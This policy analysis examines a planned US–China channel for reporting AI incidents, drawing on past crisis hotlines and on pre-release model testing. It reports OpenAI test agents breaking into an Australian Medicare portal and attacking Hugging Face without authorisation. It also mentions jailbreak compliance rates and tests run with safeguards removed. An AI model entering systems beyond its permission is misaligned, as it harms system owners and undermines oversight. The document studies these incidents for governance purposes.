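An incident channel first needs a duty on companies to report, because a government can only pass on incidents it knows about. No federal law specifically requires American AI companies to report safety incidents to the government, according to Lee and Hedlin in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*. Two bills, the AI Incident Reporting Act and the FRONTIER Act, have stalled in Congress. The accord that technology executives signed at the White House in September commits their companies to finding and fixing safety problems, but it sets no deadlines and does not require them to tell a regulator. The administration's new Super Intelligence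 Force is working on ways to report breaches and hacks, but it has no regulatory powers, so someone else would have to turn its recommendations into rules.

Some states have gone further. California's law on frontier models, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. The law defines such incidents mainly as deaths, injuries and signs of catastrophic risk, so the Medicare break-in probably would not have counted. Developers also send these reports to a state emergency office, which has no channel to the Chinese government.

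China's government has more power over its companies, but that power is divided among many offices. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, recently told developers to control how their systems behave, keep models traceable, test them and guard against loss of control. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* describes a system that relies on developer obligations, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing. Since November 2025 the CAC has also required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours. That rule applies to the victim of an attack and does not clearly require a Chinese company to report that its own agent has broken into a computer abroad. In September Chinese authorities issued version 3.0 of their AI Safety Governance Framework, which updates the official classification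 of AI risks and makes recommendations, according to PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). Lee and Hedlin suggest that the CAC could now define how companies should report, which implies that it has not yet done so.

Requiring developers to report incidents would miss many Chinese cases. OpenAI could find the Medicare break-in because the agent ran on OpenAI's own systems, which kept records. When someone downloads an open-weight model and runs it on their own computer, the developer has no records to search, and Chinese companies release many of their best models this way. Bessent said of Chinese officials, "I think that they didn't realize how powerful their open source models are", according to The News International's *U.S. proposes AI emergency alert system with China*. For these models, whoever runs the agent would have to do the reporting. Otherwise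 American companies would report far more incidents than Chinese ones, and someone in Congress would soon object to the imbalance.

It is also unclear whether the channel is operating yet. Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister who now leads the Asia Society, told the same Chinese programme in early October that, as he understood it, the channel was already running. But in a speech on 10 November, Bessent described it as something the two governments still planned to establish, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Rudd may have heard of a provisional contact between the trade teams, but no official has confirmed one.

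Triolo told VOA that each side would probably need technical staff for the job, either in its existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. The obvious American candidate is the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models, which has a budget of only $15 million a year. China has no single equivalent. The CAC, the industry and science ministries, the state planning commission and others share oversight, while many of the most experienced specialists work in private institutes that cannot demand a company's internal records. An American warning could therefore reach an official who has the authority to act on it but no way to judge whether it is true.

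The Australian case shows why a report's format and destination matter. OpenAI sent five paragraphs to a Services Australia inbox for tip-offs from the public, and staff did not look at the message for almost 36 hours. Andrew Charlton, an assistant minister, said that reports should be timely, complete and sent to the right place, and that OpenAI's had not met that standard, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*. A usable form would give the time of the intrusion, the system affected, what the agent read or changed, whether it was still active, and whom to call. Without one, even basic facts get confused. The Chinese television programme reported that the agent had entered the Institute of Health and Welfare's portal, when it had failed to get in.

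Even parties that are not rivals can want control over what is disclosed about an incident. Services Australia's security chief planned to ask OpenAI to publish nothing about the breach without mutual agreement, and staff in the minister's office worried that the company would announce it first. Washington and Beijing would want at least as much control over publicity, and a rule on which agencies could see a notice.

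### If the portal had been Chinese

Suppose the agent had been researching medical spending in China and had broken into a statistics portal of the Chinese health insurance administration, and all later dates were the same.

| Date | Days since the break-in | What happened in the Australian case | The same day with a Chinese portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 June | 0 | The agent gets in and OpenAI does not notice | It is between 2 and 3 a.m. on 19 June in Beijing; the portal's staff may or may not notice |
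| 20 July | 32 | OpenAI traces the Hugging Face attack to its agents and afterwards reviews older tests | OpenAI now has a reason to look for other cases |
| 12 August | 55 | By this date OpenAI's security team has documented the break-in | Washington could receive its first report |
| 10 September | 84 | OpenAI emails Services Australia | A Chinese agency receives the email |
| 15 September | 89 | The agency confirms the weakness, informs Australia's signals intelligence agency and takes the portal offline | China's security services learn of it |
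| 19 September | 93 | The prime minister's office learns of it | The Chinese leadership learns of it, a day before He Lifeng meets Bessent in New York |

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) gives the gap as 84 days, but that figure combines an American date with an Australian one. In a single time zone, the gap was just under 83 days.

For the first 55 of those days, nobody in the United States knew about the break-in, so nobody there could have warned Beijing. OpenAI found it while reviewing what it called "billions" of past test and training runs. A channel could have shortened the delay only if the Chinese side had noticed the intrusion and asked about it.

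A channel could have shortened the 29 days that followed. If a federal rule had given companies 72 hours to report, OpenAI would have told Washington by 15 August, and Washington could have told Beijing the next day, 25 days before the email. OpenAI said it had spent the time "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It has since said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. If the victim had been Chinese, an American company might have taken even longer, since it would probably have consulted its lawyers and its own government before writing to a ministry in Beijing.

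Beijing's reaction to the break-in depends on whether anyone noticed it. If nobody did, Chinese officials would have been unaware of it for the 84 days. They would then have learned that an American company had known about a weak point in one of their systems for four weeks, and would have wondered who else in the United States knew.

If the portal's staff had noticed in June, they would have seen an unknown visitor from American servers read internal program files, list others and create a small test file. A spy testing what a system allows might leave similar traces. Chinese investigators would also have had reason to suspect the US National Security Agency, which China's Ministry of State Security had publicly accused in October 2025 of hacking the centre that keeps the country's standard time. If they had traced the visitor to OpenAI, they would have found a company with a Pentagon contract.

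Before the September summit, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that foreign intelligence agencies could use AI for "large-scale espionage" and named OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber among the American models that create new cyber risks, according to Mint's *As Trump dismisses AI fears, China calls them ‘fearmongering’*. Someone in his ministry would have had to argue that the intruder was an AI agent looking up health spending for a test rather than spying.

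That explanation would have become easier to believe in late July, once OpenAI had linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack. But Chinese officials could then reasonably have expected OpenAI to check for other cases and report them, and each week in August without such a report would have strengthened the case for espionage.

Beijing would probably not have retaliated over a few statistics files, because governments routinely spy on each other and the damage was slight. More likely, the talks would have started badly. On the Australian timetable, the email would have reached China's leaders just as their negotiators met in New York to discuss a system for reporting AI incidents. The same 84 days would have been far more dangerous if the agent had entered a power station's control system.

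### Which incidents deserve a message

Triolo's proposed trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. The break-in at the imagined Chinese portal would meet that condition on the first day. Taken literally, the trigger also covers the Hugging Face attack, in which an American company's agents broke into a platform in the United States. Beijing might well want to hear about that attack too, since many Chinese developers publish their models on Hugging Face.

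The weakness of this trigger is that it could produce too many notices, and an office that receives many trivial alerts may be slow to open a serious one. If one test run in 100 million ended in an intrusion on the other side, three billion runs would produce 30 notices. Those figures are invented, but OpenAI disclosed six further incidents in September.

Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm. That would limit the number of messages, but it would exclude both the Medicare break-in and its Chinese version. It would also exclude an agent that has entered a hospital's network but not yet shut anything down, although a warning would do the most good at that stage.

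Bessent's standard is whether an incident threatens national security, so the sender has to guess how the victim will see it. Services Australia marked the Medicare incident as "low" in impact, but within days of learning about it, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, of Australia's "extreme concern".

Melanie Sisson separates accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. This distinction helps decide what a message should contain, because after an accident the sender has something to explain, while after a deliberate attack by criminals both governments have someone to look for. It is less useful for deciding when to send a message, since it may be unclear on the first day which kind of incident it is. Sisson's one clear rule on severity is that the leaders of both countries should hear quickly about any incident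 that affects nuclear command and control or similarly critical infrastructure.

Liu Chong offered a Chinese answer days after the September summit. He directs a centre for technology and strategy at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank with ties to the Ministry of State Security. According to Newspim, a South Korean news agency, he argues that AI changes too fast for anyone to draw a fixed line between safe and dangerous. He would have the two governments adjust their level of response as the risk changes, and agree first on a common language. They would need to settle three questions:

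- How much independent action by an AI system counts as dangerous?
- Which kinds of model behaviour count as a security incident?
- At what point should a developer slow or stop training?

Liu says none of this requires the two countries to share core technology or model parameters. He also wants American companies to take the lead in disclosing risks, because they keep their best models closed.

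A sliding scale suits agents better than a single red line, because an intrusion that looks harmless in the morning can reach a hospital by evening. But either side could rate an embarrassing incident one level too low. Washington would also resist the question about stopping training, which goes well beyond reporting. The scale would work best if the governments tied each level to facts that both could observe. One version could use Triolo's trigger for the lowest level, Chan's for the middle and Sisson's for the highest, with illustrative time limits.

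| What has happened | Who receives the message | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| An agent has entered a system in the other country without permission, with no sign of harm | The technical office | 72 hours |
| The agent is still active, or serious physical or economic harm is likely | The technical office and the lead ministry | 6 hours |
| The incident touches nuclear command and control or similarly critical infrastructure | The two leaders | At once |

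The Chinese portal case would have stayed on the bottom row. A case in which an agent was still inside a hospital network would start on the middle row, even before anyone was harmed.

Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, looks to public health for a model. The international rules on disease set a workable threshold for reporting without an exact definition. Governments ask four questions about an outbreak: whether its impact is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it could spread abroad, and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If the answer to any two is yes, they must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of completing their assessment. Similar questions would suit AI agents, which can copy a mistake across borders. But governments have often reported outbreaks late when they feared harm to trade or to their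 own reputation, and they might do the same with AI incidents.

### Whether the other side would believe it

A government may hesitate to send a notice because it could look like a confession. The Australian case partly supports that fear. After OpenAI reported the break-in, a government task force began to examine whether the company had broken the law, although officials privately thought this unlikely. The two governments could agree that a notice is a statement of facts and not an acceptance of legal responsibility. The victim could then still investigate, but could not treat the notice as an admission. Staying silent can also anger the victim. Albanese called the break-in unacceptable, but much of his anger was about the delay and the public inbox.

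The sender might also lie, but a notice that gives a time and names a system is hard to fake because the recipient can check it against its own records. Within five days, Services Australia confirmed the weakness that OpenAI had described, with help from its own testers. Chinese technicians could likewise establish what the agent had done, but they would still have to rely on the sender's explanation of why it did so.

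Some officials will see every notice as helping the other side's intelligence services. An American notice would show Beijing that a company had failed to contain its agent, and might hint at what an unreleased model can do. The best protection is to tell the victim only what it needs to know, which is what system the agent entered, when, and what it touched, but not how the model works. The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) argues more broadly for limited openness, saying that each side needs to see what the other fears about AI and what it is doing about it, without having to trust it. Still, a long series of notices would reveal which companies have trouble and how often. Governments will sometimes be unwilling to reveal that much, so they will probably use the channel more reliably for minor accidents than for embarrassing ones.

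Speed is a more practical problem. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the Hugging Face attack to trace it to its own agents, and at least most of two months in the Medicare case. A government under attack may have to decide how to respond within hours. But an early message doesn't have to identify the culprit. Beijing could report that someone using American servers had entered a particular system at a particular time, and ask whether Washington knew anything. If OpenAI had been given a date and hour in June, it could have searched a small set of records then instead of billions of runs in August. Washington could give a provisional answer first, for example that it had not ordered the intrusion and was asking its companies about it. This depends on a legal power to make the companies answer, so the missing reporting duty is a problem here too.

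The hardest case is a government that attacks on purpose and calls it an accident. *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, by the former American diplomat Kimmel, recalls that the two countries' 2015 agreement on cyber theft failed partly because neither trusted the other to judge intent, a problem no message format will fix. The timing of a notice does offer some evidence of intent. A spy has little reason to announce an intrusion that the victim has not discovered, so OpenAI's email to Canberra, although late, is easier to believe than an explanation that follows an accusation. The sender can make its account more credible by handing over records of what the agent did and helping to close the security gap. A state that reported three accidents in a year, all in the other side's power grid, would soon lose credibility.

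Chinese officials may also be more open to the idea of a runaway agent than their public criticism of American warnings suggests. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned in mid-November that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Some readers take this as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

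Officials could practise these decisions before they have to make them in a real incident. Li Yan, who heads the technology and cybersecurity institute at Liu's think tank, proposed in the Hong Kong outlet HK01 that the two countries cooperate on notifying each other of major AI incidents and rehearsing extreme scenarios. The Medicare break-in would make a good first exercise because its dates are public, it did little damage, and the portal belonged to neither country.

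## How earlier US–China crisis lines and the 2015 cyber agreement fared

A rehearsal can teach officials how to write a notice, but it can't show whether the other government will answer in a real crisis. The United States and China have set up several emergency lines since 1998, and in 2015 they made an agreement on commercial hacking that had its own contact points. When American officials tried the lines in a crisis, Chinese officials mostly did not respond. The hacking agreement did better for a time, though analysts disagree about how much of the improvement it caused.

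### The maritime agreement and the collision of 2001

The oldest military arrangement is the January 1998 *Agreement on Establishing a Consultation Mechanism to Strengthen Military Maritime Safety* (U.S. Department of Defense). It provides for annual meetings of two or three days, working groups, and special meetings if both sides want them. Both sides have to approve the agenda. The agreement contains no telephone number, no deadline for a reply and no procedure for an accident in progress. In April 1998 the two governments also announced a secure telephone link between their presidents, according to *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026).

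Shortly after 9 a.m. on 1 April 2001, an American EP-3 surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided about 70 miles off the island of Hainan. The fighter crashed and its pilot, Wang Wei, was lost. The damaged EP-3 landed at a Chinese naval airfield on the island with 24 people aboard. The American embassy asked for a meeting at the Foreign Ministry as soon as possible but at first got no response, according to a diplomat's account published by ADST (2016), an American oral history archive. Freeman and McFarland write that the ministry took 12 hours to answer the ambassador.

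China announced the April 2001 aircraft collision about 13 hours after it happened and blamed the American crew, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China-U.S. Aircraft Collision Incident of April 2001* (2001). An American general first saw the crew after more than 60 hours, and China held them for 11 days. President Jiang Zemin left for a tour of Latin America on the fourth day. Urgent requests for contact had not helped, and the turning point appears to have been a letter from Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, to a Chinese vice premier.

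The 1998 agreement had little effect on the collision or the standoff. American officers had been protesting for months about dangerous flying by Chinese pilots, so Beijing knew of the problem before the collision. During the standoff, the Pentagon suggested the agreement as a basis for discussing what had happened. Meetings under the agreement were meant to be annual, but the two militaries held only their third in April 2002, according to the U.S. Department of State (2002). The agreement gave officers a place to discuss an accident afterwards, and its drafters had not promised more than that.

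### Calls in a crisis

The Pentagon spent years asking for a faster line. On 29 February 2008 it announced a formal agreement on a defence telephone link, as Patterson reported in *Hotline to Link U.S.-Chinese Militaries*. One capital must first request a call between senior officials on an encrypted line, and the other has 48 hours or more to respond, according to Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023), an Associated Press report. The officials may talk sooner if both want to.

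David Sedney, who negotiated the link for the Pentagon, told the AP that Chinese staff answered test calls and thanked the Americans for holiday greetings. When the subject was sensitive, they said they would check with their leaders and call back, and then "nothing would happen".

The cases in the table come from Freeman and McFarland, except the 2009 encounter, which comes from the AP report. The calls did not all use the same line.

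| Year | Event | What happened when Americans made contact |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | US aircraft mistakenly bomb China's embassy in Belgrade | Jiang refuses President Clinton's call for several days |
| 2001 | The EP-3 collision | The Foreign Ministry answers the ambassador after 12 hours |
| 2009 | Chinese vessels surround a US surveillance ship | The phone rings unanswered; officials talk about 24 hours later |
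| 2016 | A Chinese ship seizes an American underwater drone | The crew acknowledges radio messages, then ignores them |
| 2020 | China fears an American attack before the US election | General Mark Milley reaches his counterpart and reassures him |
| 2022 | Nancy Pelosi, speaker of the House, visits Taiwan | Milley and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin cannot reach their counterparts |
| 2023 | An American fighter shoots down a Chinese balloon | China's defence minister refuses Austin's call |

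Only the 2020 call worked as its American designers intended. The record comes mostly from American officials, and successful calls are rarely reported, so the real success rate is probably better than one in seven. But the failures include most of the period's best-known crises.

China has also cancelled scheduled talks. It suspended military exchanges after American arms sales to Taiwan in October 2008 and January 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Military Contacts*. After Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022, China's foreign ministry announced eight countermeasures in *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022). Three cancelled military talks, including the meetings under the 1998 agreement. The other five suspended cooperation on climate change, drugs, illegal migration, cross-border crime and legal assistance in criminal cases.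 A Chinese defence spokesman called the measures a "necessary warning", China Daily reported.

The 1998 agreement required written notice from a party that could not take part in a meeting, and three months' notice from a party ending the agreement. These rules did not keep the meetings going in 2022, because China could cancel meetings without ending the agreement.

Contact was still broken off down to working-group level in March 2023, according to a Pentagon official quoted by Breaking Defense (2023). Washington cancelled contact too, calling off its secretary of state's visit to Beijing during the balloon episode.

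Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside in November 2023 to restore military contacts, but these stayed limited, according to *China e EUA acordam reforçar comunicação militar para reduzir riscos de conflito* in the Portuguese newspaper Diário de Notícias. They then grew slowly. In September 2024, the head of China's Southern Theater Command spoke by video with Admiral Samuel Paparo, the American commander in the Pacific. Two years later, the head of the Eastern Theater Command, which covers the Taiwan Strait, met Paparo in Canada, according to Global Times' *Taiwan region must understand signals from the China-US theater commanders’ meeting* (2026).

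In 2026 the two militaries met twice under the 1998 agreement, in Hawaii in May and in Shanghai in November. On 2 and 3 November they also held the fourth meeting of a working group on crisis communication, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). A US release carried by Defense-Aerospace (2020) describes the group's first meeting in October 2020, although Diário de Notícias called the November 2026 meeting the first. At the 2020 meeting both sides agreed that timely communication during a crisis was important, but less than two years later Austin and Milley could not reach their Chinese counterparts.

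The memorandum on crisis communication that China announced in September 2026 was still unfinished in early December. Progress had been slow because American officials disagreed with one another, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). The restored contacts are mostly scheduled meetings, the kind that China cancelled in 2022.

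### Why Beijing withholds contact

Freeman and McFarland take their title from the Chinese view that a hotline is a seatbelt for a speeding driver. American planes and ships regularly gather intelligence near China's coast, and every encounter carries some risk of a collision. Chinese leaders want these missions to stop, but they expect more of them if a telephone call can keep a collision from becoming a war, because the missions would then be safer for Washington. In this view, rules for safe encounters also imply that the American aircraft have a right to be there. Michael Green, who advised the White House on Asia, gave a similar account of Chinese thinking in The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum*.

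The argument is coherent, and insurers worry about the same effect when a policy makes its holder careless. But the United States kept flying and sailing near China while Beijing was refusing contact, so the refusals did not achieve their purpose. No one can measure whether a working line would have encouraged even more missions.

Freeman and McFarland offer several other explanations. Chinese strategists write about crises as chances to show resolve and gain leverage, and a quick call to calm things down could waste those chances. Hu Bo of Peking University argues that the weaker military power cannot risk being as open as the stronger one. Chinese leaders also tend to think crisis lines distract from what they see as the real cause of instability, Washington's refusal to respect China's political system and core interests.

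The last explanation is that the two countries make decisions differently. An American commander may have authority to talk to a foreign officer on the spot. A Chinese officer who did so could be accused of being under foreign influence, and nobody on the Chinese side wants to speak until the top leaders have agreed on a response, which may take days. This best explains what Sedney saw, since the staff could answer a greeting without asking anyone, and it also means that a better telephone would not have helped much.

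The 2020 and 2023 calls fit the idea that China answers when it needs information and refuses when it wants to show anger, though two cases are too few to establish a rule. In 2020, Chinese leaders feared a US attack, and Milley could tell them that none was coming. When Austin tried to call in 2023, the US had already shot down the Chinese balloon, and talking would mainly have given him a chance to explain the decision. China's defence ministry said that Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere" for a conversation.

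### The promise about commercial hacking

On 25 September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property by hacking for economic advantage. The agreement still allowed ordinary espionage. Either government could hack into a ministry to read its plans, but neither could steal a turbine design and give it to one of its own manufacturers. Washington already drew this distinction. It openly defended spying for national security but said it did not steal secrets for its companies.

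The two governments also promised to respond promptly when either asked about malicious activity coming from the other's territory. A ministerial group on cybercrime would meet twice a year to review how quickly and how well each side had responded. The US attorney general and the secretary of homeland security led the US side, and the Chinese side included the police and state security ministries. Officials could use a hotline if a request stalled. Freeman and McFarland date the hotline's creation to 2016.

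China agreed after more than two years of pressure. *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by the American security company FireEye, describes this pressure in detail. In February 2013 the security firm Mandiant, which FireEye later bought, traced years of theft from companies to a unit of the Chinese army. A few months later, Edward Snowden's leaks about American spying made it awkward for Washington to complain. In May 2014 the US Justice Department charged five Chinese officers, the first such case against employees of a foreign government, and China responded by suspending a joint working group on cyber issues. Obama authorised sanctions against hackers in April 2015 and, a week before Xi's visit that September, said publicly that his government was preparing measures against China.

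China was under pressure to accept the 2015 agreement that was absent with the military lines. If it had refused, Chinese companies could have lost access to American banks and customers, and the refusal would have spoiled a state visit.

### Counting the break-ins

FireEye examined activity between early 2013 and mid-2016 by 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for the Chinese state. It drew on its investigations of hacked companies, its monitoring of clients' networks and data from its security products. SecurityWeek reports a total of 262 break-ins, 182 of them at American organisations. FireEye counted more than 70 compromises in April 2014, 40 in July 2015 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less*.

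That is a fall of more than 90% in about two years. Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016), a Reuters report, said China appeared to be keeping its promise, citing private security executives and government advisers. But nearly half of the fall, about 30 compromises out of 65, came before the two presidents reached the 2015 agreement.

The numbers are also less exact than they look.

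- **Coverage**: FireEye sees mainly its own customers, as it acknowledges. A group that moved to targets outside that customer base would seem to have stopped.
- **Double counting**: FireEye's monthly chart shows compromises that were active, not new ones. An intruder who stayed for a year could appear in 12 monthly totals, so April 2014 did not necessarily bring 70 new attacks.
- **Late discovery**: Companies at the time often took months to notice an intruder. A report published in June 2016 would have missed many of the break-ins under way in May.
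- **Motive**: The count includes break-ins for any purpose, while the promise covered only theft for commercial gain. Even a perfect count would not show whether China had kept its word.

FireEye did not credit the agreement with the whole decline. It pointed to Xi's reorganisation of the army, which brought scattered hacking units under central control, and to his campaign against officials who used state resources for private profit. It also thought that public exposure, the criminal charges and the threat of sanctions might have made Beijing reconsider. Some hackers may also have turned to other countries. Kurt Baumgartner of the Russian company Kaspersky described a surge of spying on Russian government agencies and technology firms since late 2015, with other targets in India, Japan and South Korea, according to NDTV.

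These explanations overlap because the reorganisation made it easier for Beijing to carry out a promise that the threat of sanctions had made attractive. The agreement probably contributed to the decline after September 2015, but the figures don't show how much. FireEye found that 13 groups still broke into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016.

American officials later concluded that the theft had resumed. The US trade representative reported in March 2018 that China was still supporting intrusions into American companies, and in November a senior National Security Agency official said China had gone well beyond the limits of the agreement. A month later the Justice Department charged two men with a long hacking campaign against at least 45 technology companies. It said they had worked with China's Ministry of State Security, which fits the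 view that some of the hacking had moved there from the army. Beijing denied the accusations.

By then Washington was in a trade war with China and had reasons to accuse it, but several allies, including Britain and Australia, supported the charge. Trump's first administration had also replaced the contact group with a broader dialogue on law enforcement and cybersecurity, which met once, in October 2017. It is hard to tell whether the theft grew because the meetings stopped, since China also had less to gain from restraint once American tariffs were coming anyway.

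### Two Soviet–American arrangements

The Soviet–American hotline grew out of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when leaders waited for hours while staff decoded and translated messages, according to RSIS, a research school in Singapore. The first version opened in 1963 and used a pair of teleprinters. Operators on both sides sent test messages around the clock, so they knew the equipment and each other's habits before a crisis came. Text also gave leaders time to read and think. Freeman and McFarland write that Washington and Moscow used the line dozens of times. Both governments feared a surprise nuclear attack and knew that the other did too, so neither saw answering the line as a favour to the other.

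The naval agreement of 1972 was more modest. American and Soviet ships had been shadowing each other at close range and sometimes colliding. The United States proposed talks in March 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. Two rounds produced a text, which the American navy secretary and the Soviet naval commander signed in Moscow in May 1972, according to FAS, the Federation of American Scientists. It barred captains from, for example, aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships in mock attacks or shining searchlights at a ship's bridge.

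Naval officers ran the agreement. They passed complaints through the attachés at the two embassies and met each year to review the incidents, largely out of public view. They kept doing so after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 and the shooting down of a Korean airliner in 1983. Officers on both sides had a personal interest in the agreement, since their own crews could die in a collision. Neither navy used the meetings to argue that the other should stay out of international waters, because both wanted to sail there.

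The 1998 agreement with China differs most on that last point. The two militaries discussed safety at their May 2026 meeting in Hawaii, but the Chinese account also condemned "close-in reconnaissance" and provocation under the pretext of free navigation, according to Anadolu's *Chinese, US militaries hold talks to ‘avoid miscalculation’* (2026). U.S. Indo-Pacific Command has said the talks are not designed to resolve disagreements. American forces operate off China's coast far more than Chinese forces operate off America's, so rules for safe encounters are worth more to Washington. The meetings do now have a specific set of rules to review, which the two governments agreed in 2014 for encounters at sea and in the air.

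### How well the lessons fit AI incidents

Regular contact between technical staff seems to help, provided they are allowed to say something useful. The Chinese officers who answered Sedney's test calls had regular contact but no authority. Technical staff are better suited to discussing AI incidents than the shooting down of a balloon, because much of the first exchange about an AI incident concerns facts that an engineer can check without assigning blame. Leaders in Beijing would still have to authorise such answers in advance, or the engineer would wait for instructions as the officers did.

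A written channel would make this easier. Freeman and McFarland relay a proposal by the risk researcher Christian Ruhl for a text-only hotline, on which the receiving side could acknowledge a message without formally replying. A junior Chinese official could then confirm that a warning had arrived while the leadership decided what to say. If the warning concerned a break-in by a runaway agent, Washington would know from the acknowledgement alone that someone in Beijing had the details and could start looking for the intruder.

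A narrow scope suits an AI agreement only if officials put that scope in writing. The naval agreement covered acts that a lookout could see. The 2015 cyber promise was also narrow, but judging a breach meant knowing why a government had stolen a file and who later received it. An AI agent's unauthorised entry into a network is closer to the naval case, because the victim can find traces of it whatever the motive. Neither government has defined "AI incident", which could cover an accident, a theft or a disputed election video.

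The two countries' interests may also be more balanced here than at sea. Either country's models could be behind a break-in in the other, so each government may need the other's help. However, Beijing might revive the seatbelt argument and say that a channel for explaining accidents lets American companies keep running risky tests and apologise afterwards. A duty to fix the cause of an accident as well as report it would partly answer that objection.

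AI incidents fit worst on the need for insulation from other disputes. The AI dialogue is tied to the trade talks, and China's list of August 2022 shows that a dispute over Taiwan can stop cooperation on crime and climate as well as military talks. Dealing with a technical subject would therefore do little by itself to protect the dialogue. The exit rules in the 1998 agreement suggest that a clause promising to keep the channel open would not be enough either.

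Freeman and McFarland look for contacts that neither side would bother to cancel. They note that American and Chinese diplomats talked regularly from the 1950s until Henry Kissinger's visit in 1971, though neither government recognised the other. They also suggest a non-partisan American coordinator who would stay on when presidents change. A low-profile exchange between the offices that handle computer emergencies would also fit this approach, because cancelling it would send no public signal.

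Unofficial contacts are another fallback. In 2020, retired officers and scholars told the Pentagon that China feared an attack, which helped Milley know what to say. AI researchers in the two countries could pass on similar warnings when an AI agent escapes, though only the companies and governments would have the records to confirm what happened.

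## Exchanging methods for testing models before release

Sputnik quoted Bessent as saying in his November speech that the two sides expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Neither government would have to accept the other's assessment of a model or withhold a model that tested badly. ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the exchange involves no commitment to slow development.

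"Best practices" could mean anything from a glossary, which would reveal almost nothing sensitive, to the complete files of a hacking test. Someone could learn from those files how to attack a power company.

### How a test works

Testers start by choosing an ability that could do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks. They then write tasks that a model can complete only if it has that ability, and decide how to score the results.

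Next, testers decide whether to leave the model's safeguards on. A public model usually refuses dangerous requests, so a test with safeguards on measures what an ordinary user could get from it. A test without them measures what the model can do when it doesn't refuse, which matters if someone steals the model, finds prompts that get past its refusals, or strips the safeguards from an open-weight copy.

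Testers also try to get the best performance the model is capable of, a step they call elicitation. They might give it better tools, more time or repeated attempts, and these choices can greatly change the result. A model that solves a task in 10% of independent attempts will solve it at least once in ten attempts about 65% of the time, so two laboratories could honestly report 10% and 65% for the same model.

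Before the test, the developer should set a threshold, a result that would trigger stronger safeguards or a delayed release. Choosing it takes judgement, because a score doesn't directly measure danger. According to Huxiu's *美方报告称中国先进AI系统威胁美国国家安全* (2026), which carries a Chinese translation of a CNAS report, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 scored 38.6% on a virology test, against a human average of 22.6%. That suggests the model knows a lot about viruses, but it doesn't show whether a beginner using the model could make one.

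Finally, someone decides whether to release the model, restrict it or hold it back. A reassuring result should be interpreted carefully, because a model that fails a task 30 times in a row could still have a true success rate of nearly 10%.

### The American testers

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre, would probably take part for the United States. The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. Companies would have to join the talks too, since they build the models and run most of the tests.

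OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with the centre in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI did so in May 2026 (Gökkoyun, 2026, *Google, Microsoft ve xAI, ABD'ye yapay zeka modelleri için test erişimi sağlayacak*). By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Few Chinese institutes are likely to have comparable experience testing companies' unreleased models.

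The administration pushed Collin Burns out as the centre's director after four days because of his ties to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. This turnover is a practical problem for a technical exchange, which depends on people who remember what the other side said last time.

CAISI has also tested Chinese models, but only after their release. In September 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. When testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Two months later CAISI said Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release but still trailed the leading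 American models. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026).

DeepSeek had described V4 Pro as roughly equal to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, while CAISI placed it closer to the older GPT-5. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* adds that CAISI saw the gap between the two countries widening, while an independent index showed it staying fairly constant. According to a Russian-language account, *Правительство США утверждает, что лучшие китайские ИИ-модели отстают от американских* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored 71% on a cybersecurity test and DeepSeek about 32%, but on a public science test DeepSeek scored 90%, one point below Opus 4.6. CAISI used nine sets of tasks, two of them private, and by this account the gap was widest on the private ones.

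That pattern has at least two possible explanations. DeepSeek may have trained its model on material close to the public tests, which would inflate its scores on them, or the private tests may happen to favour the American models. Outsiders can't tell which because they can't rerun the private tests. Exchanging methods could narrow such disputes even if CAISI kept all its questions secret.

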